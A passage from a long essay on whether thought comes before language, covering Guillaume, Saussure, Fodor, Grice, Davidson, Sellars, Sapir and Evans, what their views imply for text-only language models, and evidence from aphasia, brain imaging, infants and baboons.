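This explains why two words with different functions overlap at both ends of the scale. It also fits some finer differences. French speakers say *la girafe est en voie de disparition*, "the giraffe is dying out", but *une girafe est en voie de disparition* sounds wrong, as "a giraffe is dying out" does in English. On Guillaume's account, a speaker who uses *un* is already moving towards an individual, even if she stops early, and an individual can't die out in the way a species does. The order of the two movements also resembles ordinary storytelling, in which the storyteller introduces an animal as *une girafe* and then calls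 it *la girafe*.

But another grammarian could explain the same four sentences, and the one about dying out, without any movement or operation in time. On this account, *un* introduces an example of a kind, and *le* goes with something the listener can identify, whether an animal or a species. Also, in a story, several seconds may pass between "a giraffe" and "the giraffe", far longer than operative time.

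Linguists who use the theory disagree about which way the movement goes. Hirtle and Sasseville describe *le* as widening from the singular to the universal. Monneret describes it as narrowing, so that stopping early gives the species and stopping late gives the single animal. Both versions account for the same uses of *le*, so those uses can't show which way the movement goes, and they may not show that there is any movement.

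Guillaume later found the same pair of movements in singular and plural, the verb, and the structure of the word. Sasseville extends the diagram to deduction and induction, analysis and synthesis, and the difference between traditional and reflective teaching. He then imagines a schoolgirl, Lisa, objecting that a diagram that can explain so many things ends up meaning very little. Her objection is fair, and it also applies to Guillaume.

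### Free thought and its fixed means

In *Principes de linguistique théorique*, a 1973 collection of his unpublished texts, Guillaume writes that his science studies "the defined and constructed mechanisms that thought possesses" for taking hold of itself, not the relations between tongue and thought. He believed that tongue reproduces these mechanisms faithfully. By "taking hold of itself" he meant that thought has to catch its own movement at some point, as the visitor does when she stops *un* at a single giraffe. He says that no expression is possible without this.

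These mechanisms are few and always the same, but the thought that uses them is free. In Sasseville's paraphrase, Guillaume assigns this freedom to discourse and contrasts it with everything already instituted in tongue. The visitor has to choose among the articles available in French, but she is free to say what she likes about the giraffe, or not to mention it.

For Guillaume, what comes before discourse is already language, rather than a complete thought that language then expresses. In the 1948 lecture he says that each notion in tongue brings with it the idea of its sound, though not the sound itself. A French speaker can't take the notion of a giraffe from her tongue without some silent memory of the word *girafe*. James's anticipatory intention, by contrast, contains hardly any words.

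Guillaume also held that thought makes language while making itself through language, a formula he took from the philosopher Henri Delacroix. He explained that what thought has already built shows it what it has to undertake next. Similarly, a mathematician who introduces a new notation may notice problems that she could not have stated without it.

According to Tollis (2018), in *De la théorie de Gustave Guillaume à la cognition*, Guillaume imagined in his late lectures that the human mind began in a state of "mental turbulence" and became lucid by breaking with it. This lucidity was an unconscious clarity, without which nobody could acquire knowledge. He called lucidity and knowledge the two roots of language, but he also believed that the mechanisms at work in tongue create lucidity. So he can't have thought that clear thinking came first and language merely recorded it.

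Guillaume therefore gives some support to temporal priority, since a speaker prepares something before she utters it, but hardly any to the idea that people have concepts before they have a language. His method could not easily have led him to that idea, because he reconstructs each mental operation from a grammatical form that marks it and so can't find an operation that no form marks. Hirtle reports that when Guillaume reached the general human ability to generalise and particularise, he realised he had come to the boundary between language and thought and would be leaving linguistics if he went further.

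The Russian emigrants show why it is difficult to infer thought from grammar. They could surely think about one giraffe, or about giraffes in general, before they learned any French. If so, the ability doesn't depend on having articles, and the articles show only how French expresses it. Guillaume partly recognized this in 1919. Latin had no article and French developed one, and he wrote that the article solves a "problem of thought" that lies deep in the mind and that linguists can recover by comparing languages and periods. This is the closest he comes to describing a thought that exists before the means to express it, although the people who had the problem already spoke Latin.

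### Saussure on thought before signs

Saussure left less room for thought before language. In his third course of lectures, he said there is "nothing at all distinct in thought before the linguistic sign". By a sign he meant a sound paired with an idea, such as the sound of *girafe* and the idea of the animal. He thought sound has no ready-made units either. A language divides thought and sound in a single step, and that division gives each idea its boundaries. For example, English has "sheep" for the animal and "mutton" for its meat, while French uses *mouton* for both, so "sheep" and *mouton* don't have quite the same value.

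Guillaume agreed that a tongue divides up what its speakers can think, but he held that thought makes the divisions. In his account, the mind builds tongue using the same few operations that give thought its power, and a piece of sound attaches to each part as its symbol. Toutain considers this the crucial difference between him and Saussure. On her reading, Saussure explains how distinct ideas come to exist, whereas Guillaume takes them for granted and describes how they match up with sounds.

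Saussure was describing thought without any signs, so he was denying only that thought develops before language. The woman who rejected "stubborn" already spoke English, so her case doesn't count against him.

One can also doubt that ideas depend so closely on signs. A French cook can tell a sheep from a chop, although she has one word for both. Saussure could reply that she has other signs for the difference, such as *viande*, "meat". He couldn't say this of a creature with no signs at all, so observations of infants and animals could show whether he was right.

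### Criticism and defence

Toutain argues that Guillaume's construction is bound to be speculative. Guillaume begins with the common idea that language is a means of expressing thoughts, and then defines tongue as what thought produces for that purpose. He calls the bond between a sound and its idea a "weld", but never explains how or why it forms. He also describes the operations behind tongue as "deep" and "secret", and Toutain thinks he uses "deep" in place of an explanation. She prefers Saussure's theory, and part of her complaint is that Guillaume did not adopt it. But the charge of speculation doesn't depend on that preference, because Guillaume's main evidence for a hidden operation is the set of uses he proposed it to explain.

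Bottineau (2006) acknowledges that the approach is above all introspective, and Guillaume himself called grammar at least partly a science of introspection. Unlike James's introspection, his consisted of reasoning from his own sense of what a French sentence means. Another French speaker can check that sense of the sentence, but not the mental operation Guillaume inferred from it.

The least convincing part of Guillaume's theory is a ranking of languages that occupied his last decade. He sorted them into three "areas", which he regarded as successive stages in how thought constructs language. Monneret reports that the first includes Chinese, Turkish and Basque, the second the Semitic languages, and the third the Indo-European languages, including French. Guillaume took the structure of a language as evidence of how lucid its speakers had become. Toutain objects to his habit of referring to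 "our evolved languages". A difference in how languages build words doesn't show a difference in how clearly people think, and Guillaume had no evidence about their thinking apart from the words.

Guillaume's defenders point out that he was early in treating grammar as evidence about mental processes, which is also the aim of cognitive linguistics. Tollis collects several tributes, including one from the linguist Jean-Pierre Desclés, who in 1989 called Guillaume a cognitive scientist before his time. Tollis also quotes the linguist Catherine Fuchs, who sees real cognitive concerns in Guillaume's attempt to base grammar on mental mechanisms. But she considers it an anachronism to call his work cognitive linguistics, because a cognitive theory has to connect explicitly with models of the mind or the brain. Tollis does not go as far as calling Guillaume an authentic precursor, but he notes that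 in 1959 Guillaume hoped someone would trace the mental operations he described to movements in the cortex, a goal Fuchs considers out of reach.

Even if Guillaume anticipated cognitive linguistics, that is not evidence for the operations he proposed. Cognitive linguists might be right that grammatical forms express ways of viewing a situation, without any movement from universal to singular taking place when a French speaker says *une girafe*.

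### A model that has only read discourse

Guillaume wrote nothing about systems that learn language from text, so anyone who uses his terms for them is extending his theory. The theory can be applied in two ways, depending on whether the question is about tongue or the free thought that uses it.

A text-only model learns from discourse alone. Tongue does not appear as such in its training texts, nor in what a child hears. In Guillaume's view, a child knows a language once she has grasped the mechanism behind its uses and can operate it. A model might recover something similar. The text it writes is discourse, but its weights resemble tongue because they are limited in number, stay the same from one conversation to the next, and let the model produce an unlimited variety of text.

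The giraffe sentences suggest a test for a more specific resemblance. Because a model's internal state at *girafe* can't reflect the words that follow, a researcher would have to establish the sense beforehand with a question, such as which animals are mammals or what is making that noise by the gate. She could then compare the states at *girafe* and look for a direction that runs from the universal sense to the singular one. If pushing the state along that direction turned a statement about the species into one about a single animal, after both *une* and *la*, the model would have something like extensity.

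The model would not have operative time in Guillaume's sense. A transformer normally passes every token through all its layers, so it has no movement to stop early or late. The result also would not show that French speakers do the same thing, since any system that uses articles well must somehow keep track of how many giraffes are in question.

Guillaume inferred mental operations from how speakers use a grammatical form. A good language model uses the form in the same ways, so if use is enough to establish the operation, the model performs it too. If something else could produce those uses in a model, then something else could also produce them in people, and Guillaume's inference was unreliable for people too.

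It is more doubtful whether a text-only model has anything like the free thought that uses tongue. The visitor at the zoo sees a giraffe crossing in front of her and draws on her tongue to say so. A text-only model starts from discourse, usually a question somebody has typed. One could therefore hold that nothing in the model uses its tongue, and that the model only goes from one piece of discourse to the next. Picking the next token at random doesn't give it the missing freedom, because a random pick doesn't express anything.

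On the other hand, suppose that a model explaining a contract has an internal state that already contains the verdict and controls the wording that follows. That state would belong to this one occasion and would not be part of the weights. It would also select among the things the weights allow the model to write, which is much of what thought does in Guillaume's account. Whether this would make it a free thought depends on what else a free thought requires. Guillaume says little about that, since the science he proposed studies only the means that thought uses. Researchers can use his account to decide where to look for tongue in a model, but not to test whether a thinker is using it.

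## Philosophical arguments on whether concepts need words

Neither James nor Guillaume could show whether anyone needs a language to acquire concepts. Philosophers have tried to settle the question by argument. Some argue that concepts come first, because nobody could learn a word without already being able to think of what it means. Others argue that language comes first, because nobody can have a definite thought without having learned to talk. If concepts come first, it seems harder for a text-only model to acquire any, since it begins training with none and gets only words.

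### Learning a first word

The American philosopher Jerry Fodor gave the best-known argument for putting concepts first in *The Language of Thought* (1975). Suppose a toddler is learning the word "dog". Fodor thinks she has to guess what people apply it to and then check. She might guess that it covers anything with four legs, hear someone call a cow something else, and try a narrower guess. His argument runs roughly as follows:

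1. To learn a word is to learn what it applies to.
2. The only way to learn this is to form hypotheses and test them against what people say.
3. To form the right hypothesis, the learner must already be able to represent what the word applies to.
4. She can't represent it in the language she is learning, because she doesn't know the word yet.
5. So she already has another system of representation, which can express anything the new word can.

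Fodor called this system the language of thought. He argued that nobody learns it, because learning it would take yet another language. He compared it to a computer's built-in machine code, which lets the computer run programs written in other languages.

Fodor's conclusion is hard to believe about a word like "carburettor". It implies that a child who learns the word could already represent carburettors, and that so could every child born before they were invented. Fodor could have said that the child builds the concept from simpler ones, such as fuel, air and mixing, but he argued that very few words have definitions. Most concepts therefore can't be built this way, and he accepted that a great many are innate. In *LOT 2* (2008) he went further and argued that nobody can learn any concept by testing hypotheses, though he allowed that experience might cause people to acquire concepts by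 some other process.

Training a neural network also seems to be a way of learning a word without forming guesses about its meaning. A language model never considers the guess that "dog" applies to dogs during pretraining, yet it learns to use the word well enough to explain why a vet might muzzle a dog.

Someone defending Fodor could say that training a network is hypothesis testing. Each setting of the weights is a hypothesis about which tokens follow which, and the next token in the text tests it. The developers fixed the range of possible settings when they designed the network, so in a sense it could already express everything it would later learn. But the toddler in Fodor's argument has to represent a hypothesis before she can test it, and an untrained network represents nothing about dogs. It has the concept only in the sense that training could produce it.

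A better defence of Fodor's argument is that the trained model has no concept of a dog, only a habit of producing the word in suitable places. Fodor says that concepts can be learned only by using hypotheses, so a model that never learned the concept isn't a counterexample. But this defence needs a test for having concepts that doesn't depend on how the thinker acquired them, because otherwise nothing could count against the argument.

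### Thoughts with reusable parts

The philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn argued in 1988 that human thought is productive and systematic. It is productive because a person with a finite brain can think indefinitely many thoughts. It is systematic because anyone who can think that the nurse thanked the pilot can also think that the pilot thanked the nurse. They explained both facts by saying that thoughts have parts, such as *nurse*, *pilot* and *thanked*, which a thinker can recombine by rules.

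This is a good argument that thoughts have parts, but a weaker one that they had those parts before language, because English has reusable parts too. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson*, Davidson made a similar point about languages: speakers could not learn to understand indefinitely many sentences unless they worked out each meaning by repeated operations on a finite stock of parts. So someone who thought only in English would also be productive and systematic. Fodor and Pylyshyn could show that the parts came first only if creatures without language are systematic too, and only observation can show whether they are.

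Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that a network could learn to be systematic, but objected that nothing in its design guaranteed this. A network might handle "the nurse thanked the pilot" and fail on "the pilot thanked the nurse". In *From Word Models to World Models* (2023), Wong, Grand and colleagues noted that the language models of the time could do very well on a set of problems and then fail completely after a trivial change. A model that worked with the parts of a problem should not fail so easily. But these models are several years old, and people also make mistakes when a familiar puzzle is reworded, so such failures don't show that a model has no reusable parts.

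Wong and colleagues proposed a system closer to Fodor's picture. A language model translates each English sentence into a statement in a probabilistic programming language, and a separate procedure works out which situations fit the statements and how likely each is. Given a few results from tug-of-war matches, for instance, the system can estimate who will win the next one. The thinking happens in the programs, and the language model translates. But the language model also writes new concepts as programs, and it is hard to see how it could regularly define them correctly if it had no grasp of what the words meant.

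A trained network is a counterexample to the claim that learning to use a word well requires testing hypotheses, but it doesn't show that children learn the same way. Whether the network has concepts in Fodor's sense depends instead on how systematically it handles the parts of what it writes.

### Meaning something by a word

In his paper "Meaning" (1957), the British philosopher Paul Grice put thought before language for a different reason. A tourist in Lisbon who speaks no Portuguese can tell a hotel clerk that she wants a bed by resting her cheek on her folded hands. On Grice's account, her gesture has this meaning because of three intentions. She intends the clerk to believe that she wants a bed, to recognise that she intends this, and to form the belief partly because he recognises her intention. If she had simply yawned, he might have concluded that she wanted a bed without her having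 told him so.

Grice explained the meanings of words by what speakers regularly mean when they use them, and explained what speakers mean by their intentions. Since intentions are thoughts, this makes thought more basic than language. A philosopher who accepts this explanation can't also say that people have those intentions because of what their words mean, since the explanation would then be circular.

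In *Meaning as Functional Classification* (1974), Wilfrid Sellars objected to the assumption that people always speak to affect a hearer. In his example, a woman can decide to look into the next room, but she can't decide to think there is a burglar in it. If she sees him and blurts out "There's a burglar!", she may not be trying to change what anyone else believes. Sellars calls such remarks thinking-out-loud, and he warns that anyone who overlooks them will easily suppose that all real thinking happens behind the words.

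Donald Davidson made a different objection in *Thought and talk* (1975). Once people understand a sentence, they can use it for almost any purpose, including joking, lying and telling stories. He thought this largely explains why nobody can define a sentence's meaning in terms of the non-linguistic intentions behind it.

Grice could still be right about gestures like the tourist's. But she learned English long before she went to Lisbon, so her gesture doesn't show that anyone can have such elaborate intentions before learning a language. Grice's explanation of meaning by intention doesn't settle which of the two a child acquires first.

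Grice's account separates what a text-only model's words mean from whether the model means anything by them. The words have their ordinary English meanings, just as the words on a road sign do, because people have used them in those ways. Whether the model means anything by them depends on whether it has the right intentions. It can't have had any before training, but children also learn words whose meanings other people settled long ago, and nothing in Grice's account rules out acquiring the intentions together with the words. The model would need internal states that function as intentions to make a reader believe something.

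### Knowing that one could be wrong

Davidson did not simply reverse Grice's order. He held that neither thought nor language can fully explain the other, and he allowed for thoughts that a speaker can't find words for, or that no words express. The woman who was looking for "steadfast" is therefore no problem for him. His claim is that nobody can have thoughts at all without being able to interpret what someone else says. Davidson reaches it in these steps:

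1. Every thought depends on beliefs. Even to wonder whether a gun is loaded, a person has to believe that a gun is a weapon and a fairly durable object.
2. To have a belief, a creature must have the concept of belief, because it has to understand that it could be mistaken.
3. Only by interpreting speech can a creature come to grasp the difference between a true belief and a mistaken one.
4. So only a creature that can interpret speech has thoughts.

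To see why Davidson connects mistakes with speech, suppose a neighbour looks at a plastic bird and says, "There's a heron on the pond." She may use "heron" for plastic birds too, or she may use it like everyone else and be mistaken. Her listener has to assume that she is right about most things, and since she normally says "heron" when there is a real one, he concludes that she is wrong this time. Davidson thinks we understand what a belief is only through cases like this, in which someone holds a sentence true and it is false.

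The philosopher Adina Roskies calls this Davidson's Master Argument and objects that "the concept of belief" can mean several things. If it means being able to work out that someone else has a false belief, most developmental psychologists think children can't do this until about four, but children of two and three clearly have beliefs and wishes, and say so. Some psychologists think much younger infants can do it, but if so, the ability doesn't depend on language. Either way, one of Davidson's premises is false. If the concept means only grasping that the world can differ from how one takes it to be, Roskies sees no reason why talking should be the only way to acquire it, since two people could act together on the same object without speaking.

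In "Rational Animals" (1982), Davidson admitted that he did not know how to show that the contrast between belief and truth had to come from communication, but he had no idea where else it could come from. He also suggested that surprise is a mark of having the concept of belief, because a surprised person realises that she was wrong. Roskies replies that infants too young to talk look longer at an outcome they didn't expect.

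Davidson could reasonably ask for more than a mismatch between expectation and outcome as evidence that a creature has the concept of belief. A language model constantly produces such mismatches in pretraining, and researchers measure them with $-\log p$, which they call "surprisal". If a mismatch were enough, a phone's autocomplete might have the concept of belief. An infant who stares at the wrong number of toys may well understand more than autocomplete does, but the staring doesn't prove it.

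Couto reads Davidson more modestly, as claiming only that nobody can confirm whether speechless creatures think. Davidson asks what a dog believes when it hears its owner at the door, if the owner is both Mr Smith and the president of the bank. Does it believe that Mr Smith is home, or that the president of the bank is home? Davidson can't see how anyone would decide, but concedes that this doesn't prove the dog has no thoughts. Couto treats that concession as the key to Davidson's whole position. Unlike the dog, a text-only model can produce an immediate answer when asked which of the two it means. But it learned to give such answers from people who had the beliefs, so its answers are weaker evidence of belief than theirs.

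If Davidson was right about what thought requires, a text-only model also lacks much of what an interpreter needs. His interpreter learns that Smith held "It is raining" true at eight one morning and that it was raining near Smith then, whereas the model gets the sentence but can't observe the rain. Montminy's *Triangulation, Objectivity and the Ambiguity Problem* argues that Davidson's reasons show at most that a thinker must be able to respond to a shared object together with someone else, not that it must have done so. A person who had grown up alone could meet this weaker requirement, but a model with no senses can't meet it with rain.

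A text-only model can do something like Davidson's triangulation when it discusses a document with someone. Suppose a tenant pastes in his lease and says that clause 9 allows him to sublet. The model can respond to both the clause and the tenant's claim about it, and may find that he has misread the clause. So a text-only model could come closest to meeting Davidson's conditions when it discusses texts, whereas a child starts with the things around her.

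### Words as moves in a practice

Gauker (2025) objects that Davidson never explains basic communication, because he wrongly assumes that speakers don't need to share a language. Sellars, by contrast, made a shared practice part of what concepts are. He began to develop this view in *Some Reflections on Language Games* (1954), and he often compared words with chess pieces. A coat button can serve as a pawn if the players move it as one. Similarly, Sellars thinks a noise is a word because of the role it plays in what people say and do, and that having a concept means having mastered such a role. Learners acquire this mastery from people who already have it. He concludes that distinctively human concepts come with language.

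Sellars says that every language needs three kinds of move. A text-only model can make only some of them:

| Move | Example in a person | What a text-only model can do |
|---|---|---|
| From perception to words | Sees a penny and says "Here is a penny" | Nothing with pennies, but it can identify a piece of text as a question or a quotation |
| Between words | Goes from "Lightning" to "so, shortly, thunder" | The same |
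| From words to action | Says "I will now raise my hand" and raises it | Can't raise a hand, but can write "I will list four objections" and list four |

The model's moves with text fit Sellars's scheme because he includes such moves himself. A speaker can say "This is a table", but she can also identify something as an instance of "2 + 2 = 4", or announce that she will say "2 + 2 = 4" and then say it. Sellars presents these moves as additions to a language about tables and pennies, and a text-only model has them without the part they were meant to extend. On his account, it could have a nearly full concept of a question or a sentence, while its concept of a penny would lack two of the three kinds of move. If developers connect the model to a computer, its words can also have effects outside the conversation. It might write that it will delete a file and then delete it, though it still could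 not see a penny.

Sellars's description of how people learn these moves fits language models surprisingly well. He says a speaker's talk comes to follow a pattern because some tendencies have been reinforced and others extinguished, and she needn't intend to follow the pattern or understand the rule behind it. Her parents understand the rule and correct her so that she talks as she should. She can't criticise other people's speech or her own until later.

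In pretraining, the model learns to imitate text by people who mostly followed the rules, but nobody corrects it as a parent would correct a child. The later stage, in which people score its answers, is closer to what Sellars had in mind, because the scorers know what a good answer should do. It is difficult to say how close the training has to be, and Gauker complains that Sellars never clearly explains what his moves and transitions are.

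Fodor would have asked how a toddler could learn to say "red" when she sees red things unless she could already think of them as red. Sellars's answer depends on a thesis that O'Shea (2017), in *'Psychological Nominalism' and the Given, from Abstract Entities to Animal Minds*, quotes in its best-known form: "all awareness of sorts…is a linguistic affair". A supermarket door responds to people without being aware of them as people, and a toddler can likewise respond to red things in a special way before she is aware of them as red. Her parents can then build on that response. A trained network gives Sellars some support because it shows that correct use of words can develop from responses that involved no concept beforehand.

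It doesn't show that *all* awareness of sorts depends on language. Sellars thought his account of thinking as talking was "radically oversimplified", and believed that a full explanation of what people do would need inner thoughts that are like speech only by analogy. He meant the simpler account to show that we can explain meaning and truth without starting from those inner thoughts.

### Two positions in between

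In *Language* (1921), the American linguist Edward Sapir suggested that language is more like "a prepared road or groove" for thought than a garment put on finished thoughts. He supposed that most people see it as a garment and would say they can think without speech, though not easily. He thought no human mind could have discovered a difficult theorem, or kept hold of it, without any symbols, even though nobody believes the theorem depends on the particular symbols mathematicians use.

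Sapir called the feeling of thinking without language an illusion. He argued that people mistake having images for thinking, and that they assume they aren't using language because they don't hear any words, though the words may be unconscious. Unconscious words would explain why Abigail noticed none when she wondered about Julio's car and truck. But if unnoticed words can accompany any thought that seems wordless, no report of wordless thinking could count against Sapir's view. He needed evidence, independent of his theory, that the words were there.

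His account of how thought and language developed is more persuasive, and it puts him between the two camps. He thought people first used language for purposes that involved little thought, then began to find concepts in distinctions already present in their language. New concepts then led them to stretch old words or coin new ones. He also thought that some talk expresses little thought. He compared saying "I had a good breakfast this morning" with hardly any thought to powering a doorbell with a generator strong enough for a lift.

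A model might develop in a similar way, starting with patterns of words and gradually using the distinctions behind them. Sapir locates the essence of language in how it classifies and relates concepts, more than in its sounds. But he also says that a sound has no linguistic meaning until people associate it with some part of their experience, such as the sight of a house. By that standard, a text-only model learns the patterns of words without the experience that gives them meaning. The dispute over whether text alone can give meaning is partly about whether the experience of the people who wrote the training texts can make up for this lack.

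Gareth Evans, a British philosopher, took a position that doesn't depend on whether words or concepts come first. In *The Varieties of Reference* (1982) he proposed what he called the generality constraint. Someone who can think that the kettle is hot and that the window is open must also be able to think that the kettle is open and that the window is hot. If $a$ and $b$ are things and $F$ and $G$ are properties, being able to think the thoughts on the left requires being able to think those on the right:

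$$Fa,\ Gb \quad \Rightarrow \quad Ga,\ Fb$$

Evans's generality constraint exempts combinations that make no sense, such as a number being open. The constraint is close to Fodor's systematicity, but Fodor treated systematicity as a fact about minds and inferred that they contain symbols. Evans treated generality as part of what it is to have a thought, and explained it by abilities. Someone who thinks that the kettle is hot and then that it is open uses the same ability to think about the kettle both times. They don't need an inner word for the kettle, so a creature without language could meet the constraint, and so could a network without anything like Fodor's symbols.

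To meet Evans's constraint, a model must be able to reason with a new thought as it does with familiar ones. Given "The kettle is open", for example, it should be able to conclude that steam will escape, and drop that conclusion when someone mentions the lid. Writing the sentence isn't enough, because any program that swaps adjectives can do that. Evans also requires the same ability to be at work each time. A model could give the right answers about kettles and windows by two unrelated routes, so a researcher might have to change its internal state for "open" to see whether both answers change.

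### What language-first views ask of a model

Many people doubt that a text-only model could think because it learned words without first having thoughts for them to express. Fodor and Grice give good reasons for this doubt. But Davidson and Sellars can't raise this objection, because they think every child starts out in the same position. Sellars says that a child begins by making noises that sound like words, and says something with them only once he has learned what they do in the language. If Sellars is right, a model's lack of concepts before training is no more reason to deny that it can think than the same lack is in a young child.

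Sellars also leaves room for thinking before speaking. In his simplified account, an unspoken thought is a short-lived tendency to say something. He imagines a switch that children acquire when they learn not to say everything they think. An internal state that inclined a model to call a contract void several words later would be a similar tendency. Because Sellars classifies remarks by their function, people can say the same thing in different sentences. Someone can therefore believe that concepts depend on language and still accept that a thought can come before its words and doesn't depend on a particular wording.

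Davidson and Sellars require more of a thinker than the ability to produce sentences. When a child calls a cow a dog, someone who can see the same cow corrects her, and the correction is about the cow. In pretraining, the right answer is whatever the writer put next. If a text says that whales are fish, a model that predicts "fish" is counted as correct, although the sentence is false. Sellars would say that the model has learned to follow a rule about texts rather than the rule for using the word "fish", which is about fish.

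The same training might still teach a model something about belief. The texts it learns from contradict one another, and to predict them well it has to account for one writer believing what another denies. This is part of what Davidson's interpreter does, though the model can use only other texts to judge which writer is right.

A conversation gives better evidence of whether a model understands being wrong. Suppose a model has correctly told a tenant that clause 9 of his lease forbids subletting, and he insists that it doesn't. If the model apologises and changes its answer, it has failed to distinguish being contradicted from being mistaken, a distinction Davidson thought every believer must grasp. If it keeps its answer and points to the clause, but changes its answer when he shows it a later amendment, it is at least behaving as though it understood the difference.

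## Studies of people and animals that think without language

A stroke can destroy most of an adult's language and leave much of the rest of the mind working. Doctors call this loss aphasia, and people with the most severe forms can't form or understand a sentence. Philosophers who argue about whether thought needs words usually have to imagine someone who thinks without them, but people with severe aphasia come close to being real examples.

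### Arithmetic after the loss of grammar

In *Agrammatic but numerate* (2005), Varley, Klessinger and colleagues tested three men in their fifties with extensive damage to the language areas of the left hemisphere. The men still understood many single words but had almost no grammar. When they heard "The man killed the lion", they did no better than chance at choosing between a picture of that event and one of a lion killing a man.

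The researchers then gave them arithmetic problems that also depend on order and structure. Swapping the numbers in 59 − 13 changes the problem, just as swapping the man and the lion changes the sentence. The answer to 36 ÷ (3 × 2) is 6, but someone who ignores the bracket and works from left to right gets 24. The problems were written in digits, and the men worked on them with pencil and paper.

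| Task | S.A. | S.O. | P.R. |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming pictures aloud (out of 60) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Matching spoken reversible sentences to pictures (out of 100, chance 50) | 49 | 32 | 38 |
| Reversible subtraction (out of 40) | 40 | 35 | 37 |
| Reversible division (out of 40) | 37 | 34 | 38 |
| Problems with brackets (out of 64) | 45 | 52 | 43 |

They got a fair number of the bracket problems wrong, but only seven of their errors in total came from working from left to right. S.A. and S.O. probably weren't calculating silently in number words either, because they handled number words less reliably than digits. S.O., a former university professor, wrote the correct number word for a small pile of counters only 14% of the time, though he always got the digit right.

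So these men were not solving the problems by turning them into English sentences. But they were still using symbols, and they had learned what those symbols meant decades earlier, at school, from people who talked to them. Varley and colleagues limit their conclusion to the mature mind and accept that number words and grammar may help children learn mathematics. Adams (2020), in *Global aphasia and the language of thought*, takes such research as evidence for Fodor's inner language. The research does suggest that the men had some way of representing numbers other than English, but the structure they handled so well was already in the written notation.

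Other kinds of reasoning can survive too. Varley and Michael Siegal reported in 2000 that a man with severe aphasia could still reason about causes and about other people's mistaken beliefs. *Intact 1st and 2nd order false belief reasoning in a patient* describes another man, PH, who was almost perfect at working out what someone with a false belief would think, although he had lost the grammar people use to talk about beliefs. The New York Times (2024) describes a puzzle in which people with aphasia see that 123 goes with 321 and work out that 456 goes with 654. Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson review many such cases in *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought* (2024) and call the evidence "unequivocal".

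Reasoning can survive aphasia, but people with aphasia often reason worse than other stroke patients. In *Impaired reasoning and problem-solving in individuals with language impairment due to aphasia*, Baldo, Paulraj and colleagues (2015) compared 37 people who had aphasia after a left-hemisphere stroke with 23 who had a left-hemisphere stroke without losing language. When asked to put pictures in order to tell a story, the people with aphasia scored 35% on average and the others 61%. This difference remained significant after adjusting for age, education, time since the stroke and the size of the damage. On a task that needs less reasoning, spotting what is missing from a drawing, the averages were 49% and 69%, and the difference was not significant after the same adjustments.

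Baldo and colleagues conclude that language supports complex reasoning, perhaps because people use inner speech to keep track of a problem. But the two gaps are similar in size. By the test's own norms, seven of the 37 people with aphasia were significantly impaired at spotting missing parts and only five at ordering the pictures. If reasoning had suffered most, one would expect the opposite. Strokes also damage neighbouring areas together, so two abilities can decline together without either depending on the other. A few people who reason well with almost no grammar are enough to show that grammar isn't necessary for that reasoning. Group averages are better suited to showing whether language helps people reason, which it may well do.

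### The language network during reasoning

Edward Sapir thought that words accompany all thinking, even when the thinker doesn't notice them. Researchers can look for signs of these words with brain imaging. They first locate a person's language network, a set of areas mostly in the left frontal and temporal lobes. To do this, they compare her brain activity while she reads sentences with her activity during a similar task without language, such as reading lists of made-up words. Then they give her a task that requires thinking and check whether the same areas are active.

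Fedorenko and colleagues report that the brain's language network responds when people hear, read, say or write sentences, but hardly at all when they do arithmetic, solve logic problems, or work out what someone else believes. Two other sets of areas respond instead, one to difficult problems in general and the other to reasoning about minds. *Animacy semantic network supports causal inferences about illness* reports a similar result for causal inference. Although its 20 participants were reading, their language areas were no more active when a passage required them to infer that one event had caused another than when it required no such inference.

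These results are evidence against Sapir's view, but only for the tasks people have done in scanners. If people did mental arithmetic in silent words, the brain areas that respond to silent reading should be active while they do it. But nobody has scanned a person wondering, as Abigail did, which vehicle Julio would bring, and a scanner can miss brief or weak activity. Some neuroscientists think this research relies too heavily on scans, or doubt that one can separate the structure of language from its use.

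Activity in the language network doesn't prove that a task needs language, either. *The Language Network Is Recruited but Not Required for Nonverbal Event Semantics* reports that the language areas of healthy people responded to pictures of events. But S.A. and P.R., two of the men from the arithmetic study, could still understand the events when given a picture task. The healthy participants may have been putting the pictures into words out of habit. Because imaging shows only which areas a person is using, researchers have to study the effects of brain damage or some other interference to learn which areas a task requires.

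### Infants and baboons

Everyone in these studies had used a language for years before the stroke or the scan. Testing for developmental priority, meaning having concepts before learning any language, requires younger participants or other species.

Infants are a difficult case because they hear speech from birth, and it affects them early. *Infants' advances in speech perception shape their earliest links* reports that at three to four months, infants in English-speaking homes formed categories of objects while listening to German, which has a rhythm similar to English, but not while listening to Cantonese. Infants' early concepts might therefore depend partly on the language they hear.

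Susan Hespos and Elizabeth Spelke avoided this problem in 2004 by testing a distinction that English-speaking parents rarely make. Korean uses one verb for putting something into a tight-fitting container, like a cassette into its case, and another for a loose-fitting one, like an apple into a bowl. English speakers say "in" for both. Hespos and Spelke showed five-month-olds from English-speaking homes one kind of fit until they lost interest, then showed them both kinds. The infants looked longer at the new kind, whereas English-speaking adults tended to ignore the difference.

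The infants can't have learned this distinction from English. It is less certain that they had a concept of a tight fit, because an infant can notice that something looks different without being able to reason about it. Scientific American describes an experiment closer to reasoning. Infants watched a dinosaur and a flower disappear behind a wall, and then saw a cup scoop up the dinosaur. If the wall came down to reveal a second dinosaur instead of the flower, they stared significantly longer. They had apparently worked out which object should be left, although the only evidence for this is how long they looked.

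Animals don't raise the problem of early exposure to speech. In 2003, Thore Bergman, Jacinta Beehner, Dorothy Cheney and Robert Seyfarth published an experiment with wild baboons in Botswana. Female baboons inherit their rank from their mothers, so whole families rank above or below one another. The researchers recorded threatening grunts and frightened screams from individual females, combined them to sound like one baboon threatening another, and played them to other baboons through a hidden loudspeaker. In some recordings, the lower-ranking female made the threat and the higher-ranking one screamed. Listeners reacted more strongly to these reversals when the two females came from different families than when they came from the same one.

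To react this way, a baboon has to register which female threatened and which one screamed, and know something about both families. This distinction resembles the difference between the nurse thanking the pilot and the pilot thanking the nurse, which Fodor and Pylyshyn used to argue that thoughts have reusable parts. The baboon's reaction is good evidence that an animal with no language can represent who did what to whom. It is weaker evidence of a general ability to recombine thoughts, because baboons may do this only with rank and kinship, which matter a great deal to them. Learning symbols may also extend what an animal can do. Baldo and colleagues mention research in which chimpanzees with language training solved problems better than chimpanzees without it, though such training also involves a lot of practice with human tasks.

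### Numbers and beliefs without a shared language

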